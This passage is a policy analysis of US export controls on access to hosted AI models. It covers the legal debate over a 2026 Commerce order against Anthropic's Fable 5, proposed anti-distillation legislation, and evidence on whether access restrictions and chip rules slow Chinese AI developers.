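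Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might control. Weights are the easiest to justify controlling legally because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees who handle them but almost no customers. Commerce could also control dangerous answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. The June letter seems to have controlled all use of the running model, which is the hardest of the three to justify.

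A person or company can export technology by sending it out of the country or by releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. The law calls the second a "deemed export" and treats it as an export to the foreign person's home country. For example, an engineer in California makes a deemed export by showing controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that sending a prompt and receiving an answer meets this definition. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the underlying technology and that potential access isn't enough. Someone who asks Fable 5 to check a contract sees the answer but learns nothing about the weights or the code that runs the model. BIS also treated remote use as something other than an export in its 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions on cloud services. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein add that the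 House would have had little reason to pass the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had the power to control remote use.

The Harvard essay also compares a hosted model with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read. A computer turns it into object code, which the computer can run but people can barely understand. Giving controlled source code to a foreign national in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backward from it to something like the source.

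This comparison fits a Canadian who uses Claude in San Jose better than one who uses it in Toronto, because the exception for object code covers only releases inside the United States. Sending the same program abroad is still an export. The 2014 opinion is a closer match for the user in Toronto, since it dealt with people abroad who used software on a US server without receiving a copy.

Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for published material. The EAR don't cover software that its owner has made widely available, and according to the Harvard essay, Fable 5 could plausibly qualify. But Anthropic had distributed only the model's answers. It is awkward to argue that selling the use of Fable 5 published the model while also arguing that this use doesn't transfer the model to customers. A lawyer could make both arguments in the alternative, though each would slightly weaken the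 other.

### Distillation as a form of transfer

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation. If a customer can use enough of a model's answers to train another with similar abilities, a developer that grants access gradually gives away what it meant to keep on its servers. Anthropic would find it awkward to tell a court that use reveals nothing of value, because it has accused Chinese developers of taking Claude's capabilities this way.

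The Harvard essay answers with the object code comparison. It argues that the chance of distillation shouldn't turn a chat with Claude into a release, just as the chance of laborious reverse engineering doesn't turn object code into one. The argument is strong for ordinary users. A lawyer in Toronto who sends 50 prompts a day to Fable 5 has no prospect of reproducing it. But extraction is more than a theoretical possibility for a company that collects millions of answers to train its own model.

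Even then, it would be hard to determine when the export happened, because no single answer transfers the ability and the distiller never receives the weights. BIS could write a rule that treats organized, large-scale collection of answers as a transfer of technology, which would be easier to defend than treating every prompt as one. Such a rule would cover distillers from any country, but it would not restrict a Chinese-owned freight company that uses Claude to schedule trucks.

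### Two views of the order, and a lawsuit

Rozenshtein called the order's legal basis plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which powers Commerce was using. He too doubted that remote use is an export. He thought a ban on all foreign access would need a further justification, namely that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers.

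Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree mainly about the model's answers. Rozenshtein thinks an answer could count as technology if someone needs it to build or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This would avoid the question of what counts as a release, because the user plainly receives the answer. The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick's letter named the two models and no particular kind of answer, and that answers nobody has asked for yet are only potential technology. The Harvard essay has the better argument about the letter as written, though a narrower letter about exploit code might survive the same criticism. Neither letter would support an ownership test, because nearly everything a freight company asks for is uncontrolled.

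The essay also considers the president's sanctions power under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so the definition of an export matters much less under IEEPA. But the act protects the free flow of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the essay describes sanctions as an even less secure legal basis than export controls for an order like June's.

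A court may never decide these questions, although one company has sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) says the complaint accuses the government of exceeding its authority under ECRA and other laws.

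Commerce lifted the requirement a week later, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. The government could argue that the case is moot because Legion has access to its model again. Legion could reply that Commerce might send another letter at any time, and Kessler's testimony would support that argument. Anthropic is not a party to the case. Its litigation concerns the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk and doesn't address exports. A judge ruled for Anthropic in that litigation in August, and an appeals court ruled against it in September.

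### Measures against companies that copy models

The government has also considered punishing those who copy US models, which avoids the question of whether ordinary use is an export. On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing entities based mainly in China of distillation. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026), the memorandum promised wider information sharing among developers, help in detecting unauthorized extraction, and work with the industry on holding offenders accountable. It created no penalty. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* called for specific accountability measures to follow.

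| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Tells agencies to help developers detect distillation | Issued April 23 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Identifies distillers in China and Russia and has the government consider sanctions | House committee advanced it in April, apparently no floor vote |
| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Requires a public list of distillers, Entity List additions and frozen assets | Introduced August 5, in the Senate Banking Committee |
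| Husted–Warner package | Four bills, one of which requires yearly reports on China's AI capabilities | Introduced in August |
| Entity List additions for distillation | Would require licenses for exports to the listed developers | None reported |

The most detailed proposal is the BLADE Act, which Republican Bill Hagerty and Democrat Andy Kim introduced with two other senators. The bill, the US Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve bypassing access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that forbid such training. The Commerce Department could infer that purpose from the volume and timing of requests, from coordinated accounts, or from a focus on particular capabilities.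 Anthropic uses much the same evidence to identify distillers.

Commerce would have 180 days to determine who had carried out such attacks. BIS would have to add them to the Entity List within 210 days, along with any subsidiary in which their combined ownership is 50 percent or more. The president would have to freeze their US assets and bar transactions in their property, but could waive the penalties after certifying to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

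The asset freeze may matter more than the listing for model access. The Entity List restricts exports of items under the EAR. If use of a hosted model isn't an export, OpenAI could lawfully keep selling API access to a listed company, although the company would find it harder to buy chips. Under an asset freeze, US companies ordinarily couldn't do business with the company. The Treasury usually treats companies at least half owned by a sanctioned group as sanctioned too, so every US seller would have to drop the group's Singapore subsidiaries, much as Anthropic already does. Chinese groups that hadn't copied anything could still buy from OpenAI and Google.

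The bill would also penalize foreign resellers that knowingly sell accounts to customers excluded by a developer's location restrictions, with an exception for tools that help people in China get onto the open internet. Because the definition mentions only location, it would apparently not cover a reseller that helps a Chinese-owned company in Singapore get around Anthropic's ownership test by supplying it with Claude, unless the company was also distilling the model. The definition would not cover American resellers at all. Congress could make the bill support ownership tests by adding the word "ownership" to the clause.

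Another difficulty is that a developer's own terms would help determine who faces federal sanctions. A developer could make a practice punishable by forbidding it in a contract, or excuse it by giving permission. The bill protects authorized distillation, which is common in research. Commerce would also depend on accusations from companies that compete with the accused, and those companies' participation in the bill's consultations would be voluntary. The accused would need a way to challenge evidence they might never see in full.

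Several writers want the government to act without waiting for Congress. Just Security published a proposal to list the responsible Chinese developers first and build up to a dedicated sanctions program, arguing that private defenses don't deter distillers enough to change their behavior. In mid-November, Hansen was still calling for both a listing and passage of the House bill. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that as of October BIS had listed no Chinese developer over distillation.

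The delay probably stems partly from BIS's wider inactivity. In July, S&P Global reported that the agency had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The US had also been easing restrictions in exchange for concessions, for example by suspending the Affiliates Rule in return for access to rare earths. BIS could list DeepSeek under its existing powers, so the obstacle appears to be political.

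### What each view can take from June

Supporters of voluntary refusal can point out that the government's order was far cruder than Anthropic's own ownership test. Even so, Anthropic itself repeated during the dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law, and afterwards it asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

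The events of June also strengthen the case for a rule that binds every seller. Commerce showed that it could halt a leading US developer's sales of a model within hours, which no industry agreement could do. But it did so through a private letter to one company, backed by penalties, so a customer who lost Fable 5 could turn to GPT-5.5, just as a customer can when Anthropic refuses it voluntarily. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government did ask OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, but apparently without a legal order.

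Critics of all restrictions can cite the American company and the British testers who lost their main tools, though none of them posed the danger that worried Commerce. These harms came from a rule that was based on nationality and took effect immediately, so they are weaker evidence against a narrow rule about Chinese-controlled companies. But they show how far officials may go when no published rule limits them, and the officials who wrote the letter would also write the narrow rule.

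### What a model-access rule would need

Congress would need to settle the legal basis for controlling the use of a model. If the Remote Access Security Act passed, BIS could argue that using a hosted model counts as remote access to the model. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few lines to the bill that name hosted models. BIS would also have to define which models the rule covers, perhaps through 0Y521, a temporary category in its control list. Mayer Brown suggests using this category to publish a common standard for all developers. BIS may need no new law for a much smaller group of customers, because § 744.6 of the EAR already restricts Americans from knowingly providing services that support Chinese military intelligence.

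Hoefer describes two ways to decide which models a rule would cover. An incremental-risk rule would cover a model only if it gave an adversary something the adversary couldn't get elsewhere. A capability-based rule would cover any model with a sensitive ability, even if comparable models were already on sale. The second is easier to administer, and Hoefer warns that waiting for proof may mean acting too late, since nobody can take back a capability that has spread.

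That warning applies less to access than to weights. A developer can't recall downloaded weights but can end access by closing an account, although a distiller would keep the answers it had already collected. A model-access rule could therefore take the narrower approach. It might cover only models clearly ahead of anything available outside US control, and lapse for each model after six months unless BIS found that the model was still ahead. Anthropic's tests with Kimi K2.7 would have counted against the June order under that standard, at least for the weaknesses in Amazon's report.

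The rule should apply to companies, regardless of any individual's nationality. A Chinese citizen who works for a German bank poses little of the risk that worries Anthropic, and if the bank had a Chinese parent, its American employees would be just as useful to that parent as its Chinese ones. The headquarters test in the November chip rule would suit this purpose. A model-access rule would have to bind cloud hosts and resellers as well as developers, and all of them would have to ask customers about their parent companies.

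Checking documents for every customer would be expensive. If a developer has a million business accounts and each full review costs $500, the low end of what banks reported, reviewing them all would cost $500 million. If every customer stated its parent company under penalty of losing the account, and the developer reviewed only the 2 percent that spent the most or looked suspicious, the cost would fall to $10 million. Distillers spread their requests over many small accounts, so the developer would have to add up accounts that share payment details or send coordinated prompts before deciding which to review. It would also need legal protection if it checked honestly and a customer deceived it, because otherwise the safest response would again be to shut the model off for everyone.

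The four House members asked Commerce in their June letter what evidence it had used, whether other developers faced the same standard, who could restore access and by what criteria. With a published rule, Commerce would answer those questions before anyone lost access. Ordinary customers would need time to move their work elsewhere, and the 90 days that the chip rule gives existing data centers would be a reasonable model. Commerce could keep its power to send a letter in emergencies, as long as the letter gave reasons and expired after perhaps 30 days.

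Suspected distillers should not get the 90-day grace period, because one that moves as quickly as MiniMax did could collect most of what it wanted before the rule took effect.

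## Whether refused access slows Chinese developers

Company bans, chip rules and proposed sanctions all rest on the assumption that refusing access makes US frontier models more expensive for Chinese developers to replicate. For most of 2026, the public evidence for this was indirect. In November, people inside Chinese companies began telling reporters that the restrictions were slowing them down.

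### The reports of November 2026

Z.ai (Zhipu) planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. Reuters reported the delay on November 26, in a story carried by The Business Times. Two unnamed people confirmed the delay, but only one gave a cause, saying that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The same person said Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, and that the new US limits on computing power could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

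GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), four times as many as Z.ai's existing model. A training run of that size can easily fall behind schedule for ordinary engineering reasons. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, the delay to GLM-5.5 has set Z.ai back less than it seems.

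The second report, The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, says that Moonshot gave up a deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center in the week the US announced its rule on remote compute. Renting a B300, one of the Blackwell chips, cost $7.19 an hour in November. At that price, $150 million would buy about 21 million chip-hours, or 2,400 chips for a year. DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a seventh of those chip-hours, on much slower chips.

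This is the best evidence of the three because it involves a specific transaction and the timing fits. But although Moonshot has lost an input, none of its models is late yet. It released Kimi K3 in July 2026, so on its usual six-month schedule Kimi K4 isn't due until January 2027. The forecast that K4 might slip to mid-2027 assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing.

The third report is an internal estimate that DeepSeek researchers made in October. They put their lag behind the best US models at roughly three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if distillation became impossible. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) relays the estimate without naming the outlet that obtained it. Its source is probably The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access*, published a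 day earlier. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives the nine-month figure, but repeats the same leak and doesn't independently confirm it.

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that all the figures on delays come from insiders. Insiders know things that outsiders don't, but if a company's model is late because a training run failed, its employees may prefer to blame the US government.

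Two larger companies have publicly predicted slowdowns. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, which summarizes a Bloomberg broadcast, reports that Tencent said in November its next model would be late and development would slow. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year. Both companies answer to shareholders, so their statements deserve more weight than a leak. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Bloomberg that the chip restrictions were responsible.

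### How far behind Chinese models are

The lag between US and Chinese models is usually the number of months between a US model first reaching a given level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* puts the average lag since 2023 at about seven months.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that models can be compared over several years. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank SCSP, uses Epoch's chart to estimate the gap between the best US and Chinese models at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 points in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

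These changes don't closely match the timing of the company bans. OpenAI blocked its API in China in July 2024, and six months later the gap had narrowed to 3 points. It widened again during 2025, but Anthropic adopted its ownership test only in September of that year. SCSP itself warns that benchmark scores can't show how much of Chinese developers' progress came from distillation rather than their own work.

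Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, found that the best Chinese models trailed US ones by 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to 金融界's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). The last figure matches scores on one benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek got 81.1 and the top Anthropic model 83.4. A gap of 3 percent can still represent many months of work, because the last few points on a test are often the hardest to get. But Anthropic was closing accounts throughout this period, so the narrowing gap weakens the claim that account bans alone were holding Chinese developers back.

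People at the companies tend to estimate in months:

| Who made the estimate | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng | July 2026 | 6 to 18 months |
| Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic | July 2026 | 6 to 9 months |
| Chhabra, if there had been no distillation | July 2026 | 12 to 18 months |
| DeepSeek researchers | October 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek researchers, if distillation ended | October 2026 | 9 months |

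DeepSeek's researchers estimate that distillation saves Chinese developers three to six months, and Anthropic estimates six to nine. The two companies are competitors with opposite interests in the policy debate, so their agreement that distillation helps substantially is some evidence that it does. Neither has published the method behind its estimate. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang attributed China's lag mainly to limited computing power, not to a shortage of talent.

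### A longer lag or slower progress

DeepSeek's estimate and Moonshot's forecast describe different kinds of harm. Let L₀ be the lag today, in months, and r the number of months of US progress that a Chinese developer matches each month. After t months the lag is:

L = L₀ + (1 − r) × t

If DeepSeek's lag rises from five months to nine and stays there, DeepSeek loses four months once, and r dips below 1 before returning to 1. But if Moonshot takes 12 months between releases instead of six, and each release improves as much as before, r falls from 1 to 0.5 and Moonshot's lag grows by six months each year. Moonshot would probably put more into each release if it had longer to prepare, so its lag should grow more slowly than that.

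The lag also depends on how fast US developers advance. Sun expects it to widen over the next two years as US companies adopt stronger Nvidia chips, and it could widen even if Chinese developers don't slow down.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how the gap would change if US developers slowed down. They separate homegrown capabilities, which come from China's own chips, talent and data, from capabilities derived from the United States. A developer that relies mostly on distillation would have less to copy during a US slowdown, while one with strong research of its own could keep catching up. Today's lag in months would be the same for both.

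### How much distillation improves a model

Outsiders can't easily measure what DeepSeek or Moonshot gained from Claude. Just Security notes that the gain probably varies with the ability a developer wants to copy, the design of its model and how well it can use the data. Published experiments give a better idea of what is possible, although they use much smaller models.

For its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters in two ways. The first was distillation, which here meant training the model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. That version scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high school mathematics exam. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. That version scored 47 percent and R1 itself scored 79.8 percent, so distillation closed almost four-fifths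 of the gap between the reinforcement learning version and R1.

A small amount of training data can greatly improve a model's score. In early 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 problems with reasoning and answers from a Google model, then trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 of them. Its score on the same exam rose from 26.7 to 50 percent. Training on all 59,000 instead brought the score to 53.3 percent, or one more correct answer on the 30-question exam.

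Anthropic estimates that its October safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. This may hinder distillers less than the figure suggests, because Muennighoff's team discarded 98 percent of its examples and lost very little performance. But the team had picked the 1,000 it kept for quality, difficulty and variety, and it had the teacher's full reasoning, which Claude now withholds. Long programming tasks may also require far more examples than school mathematics. Anthropic's safeguards may therefore hinder distillers more by making each answer less useful than by reducing the number they collect.

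Distillation helps less as the student model's ability approaches the teacher's. Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found in 2025 that it beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of computing power, which rises with the student's size, and that a stronger teacher sometimes produces a worse student. They used the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which Claude's customers don't get, so their results don't apply exactly to distilling Claude.

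DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion in the R1 paper. It wrote that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current frontier might still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A Chinese developer can get close to Claude by distilling it, but probably needs its own research and many chips to overtake it.

### The price of three million answers

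Suppose a Chinese developer wants 3 million correct answers to hard programming problems, and already has the problems. Each prompt is 2,000 tokens long and each answer is 4,000. The US model costs $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output, and all its answers are correct. One exchange costs:

(2,000 × $5 + 4,000 × $25) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.11

The developer could instead have its own model attempt each problem repeatedly until an answer passes an automatic test. If an attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, a correct answer costs a ÷ p on average. If a B300 GPU rents for $7.19 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second (7.2 million an hour), a million tokens cost about $1. A 4,000-token attempt then costs $0.004 to generate and $0.016 to test, so a is $0.02.

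| Source of the answers | Cost per correct answer | Cost of 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| US model through a reseller, at a tenth of the price | $0.011 | $33,000 |
| Own model, which solves 1 problem in 5 | $0.10 | $300,000 |
| US model at the standard price | $0.11 | $330,000 |
| Own model, which solves 1 in 50 | $1 | $3 million |
| Own model, which solves 1 in 1,000 | $20 | $60 million |
| Programmers who take an hour each at $50 | $50 | $150 million |

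All the inputs except the B300's rental price are assumptions, but the pattern holds across a wide range of values. Losing the US model adds almost nothing to the developer's cost on problems its own model already solves fairly often, but multiplies the cost by about 180 on problems its own model almost never solves. This supports the argument that refusal hurts most when a US model has a distinctly new ability.

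The larger numbers somewhat overstate the damage. A model that learns from its first successes will solve more of the remaining problems, so its success rate won't stay at 1 in 1,000. A few thousand good examples may also be enough, in which case the developer doesn't need 3 million. But many valuable tasks, such as planning a large software project, have no automatic test. The developer would need people for those, and 3 million hours of work would take 1,500 programmers a year.

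A large developer could afford even the $60 million, which is less than half of what Moonshot had agreed to spend in Indonesia. Time and computing power may be bigger obstacles than the price of the data.

### Computing power rented abroad

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, estimates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that renting chips abroad through the cloud could increase China's access to advanced computing power by at least 60 percent in 2026. It bases this on reports that Chinese companies might rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. With a 60 percent increase, Chinese companies would rent 60 units of computing power for every 100 they had from other sources, so rented chips would provide about 38 percent of the total (60 ÷ 160).

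A researcher on the Bloomberg broadcast said that Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled chips each supply about a third of the computing power inside China. If both estimates are right, rented chips are China's largest single source of computing power, well ahead of the other three at roughly 21 percent each. Both estimates are uncertain, particularly on smuggling. The rented total may also include chips in the United States, which the November rule doesn't cover.

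Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to Moonshot's Kimi K3. The company's dependence on rented chips makes its prediction of longer gaps between releases more believable.

Prices also suggest that computing power is becoming harder for Chinese developers to get. Controlled chips have become more expensive inside China, while B300 rental prices fell 7 percent from the end of October to late November. A headline in The Business Times describes Asian data centers looking for US clients to replace Chinese demand. Rental prices tend to fall anyway as newer chips arrive, so the rule may explain only part of the drop.

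### Safeguards or the chip rule

Anthropic announced stronger safeguards against distillation on October 12, and the chip rule took effect on November 19. Because the two came only five weeks apart, almost any delay in 2027 could be due to either. Delays that began before the rule are easier to attribute.

| Reported effect | Timing | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek researchers expect a nine-month lag | October, before the rule | None yet: they assumed an end to distillation |
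| Moonshot's distillation work slows | Undated | Safeguards |
| GLM-5.5 misses its November date | Mostly before the rule | Safeguards in part, perhaps engineering problems |
| Moonshot drops the Indonesian deal | Just after BIS announced the rule | Chip rule |
| GLM-5.5 slips into 2027 | Forecast | Chip rule |
| Kimi K4 slips to mid-2027 | Forecast | Chip rule |

The rule is very unlikely to have caused GLM-5.5 to miss November. Training a model this large takes months, and the rule's grace period, which lasts until February 2027, could in principle have let Z.ai keep using any chips it had already rented. The rule affects expansion well before then. The News International reported on November 26 that Nvidia had stopped shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

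The only date given for Tencent's delay is November, so it is unclear whether the company was responding to the new rule or to the chip controls already in place.

Even with perfect records, it might be impossible to determine how much of a delay each restriction caused, because distillation and computing power can partly replace each other. Shortly before the rule took effect, Reuters wrote that wider distillation could undercut the curbs on chips (carried by Deccan Chronicle as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, 2026). Suppose that losing only Claude would delay a developer by two months, since it could use more chips instead, and that losing only rented chips would also delay it by two months, since it could distill more. Losing both might delay it by nine months. Five of those months would result from the combination and couldn't be attributed to Anthropic's or BIS's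 restrictions alone.

Comparing Moonshot and Z.ai may eventually help separate the effect of the chip rule from that of safeguards against distillation. US developers accuse both companies of distillation, but the two use different chips. Moonshot trains on rented overseas chips, while Z.ai has partly opened its own data center, which uses Chinese ones, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. If Moonshot falls much further behind than Z.ai after February 2027, the chip rule would be the more likely reason. If both slow down equally, the safeguards would look more important. With only two companies, though, one failed training run could make the comparison misleading.

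### How the cost fades

The quickest response for a developer that can no longer distill one company's models is to distill another's. Reuters reports that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. A person familiar with the company said that Google's and Meta's latest releases made their models attractive substitutes. If the substitutes are nearly as good, Moonshot loses little more than the time it takes to switch.

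Downloadable models let Chinese developers learn from each other's progress. Z.ai can run a copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its own chips and collect millions of answers with their full reasoning, and no one can close its account. K3 is only a partial replacement for Claude, because developers can't easily use it to train an ability it lacks. But to delay every Chinese developer, a US restriction has to delay the leading one, since the others can copy whatever it releases. If Moonshot releases K4 six months late, every company that hoped to learn from it has to wait.

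Published research also spares developers some failed experiments. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that its o1 model could reason through hard problems, but didn't explain how it had trained the model. Four months later, DeepSeek described its own method in the R1 paper, which let other developers skip much of the trial and error. They still needed chips to train their own models.

People also carry know-how between companies. tilmanr and Schaeffer list staff returning to China among the sources of US-derived capability, along with espionage and RL environments (ready-made practice tasks that developers buy for reinforcement learning). An engineer who remembers which of two training methods worked can save a new employer months. Ownership tests and chip thresholds don't cover what an engineer remembers. There seems to be no good estimate of how much returning staff contribute.

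Chinese chips are the slowest remedy, but they could have the largest effect. Alibaba says it will train its next model on them, and DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some of its training. Sun thinks that domestic chips can handle some of the work of running models, but that training a frontier model still requires the most advanced processors. Alibaba's next model will be an important test of that view. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers and is trying to rent more capacity in Europe, where the US rule also applies.

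Experts told AFP that the curbs limit China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own faster, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026). Alibaba expects its cloud business to return to its earlier growth rate in 2028, which suggests that it expects the shortage to last a year or two.
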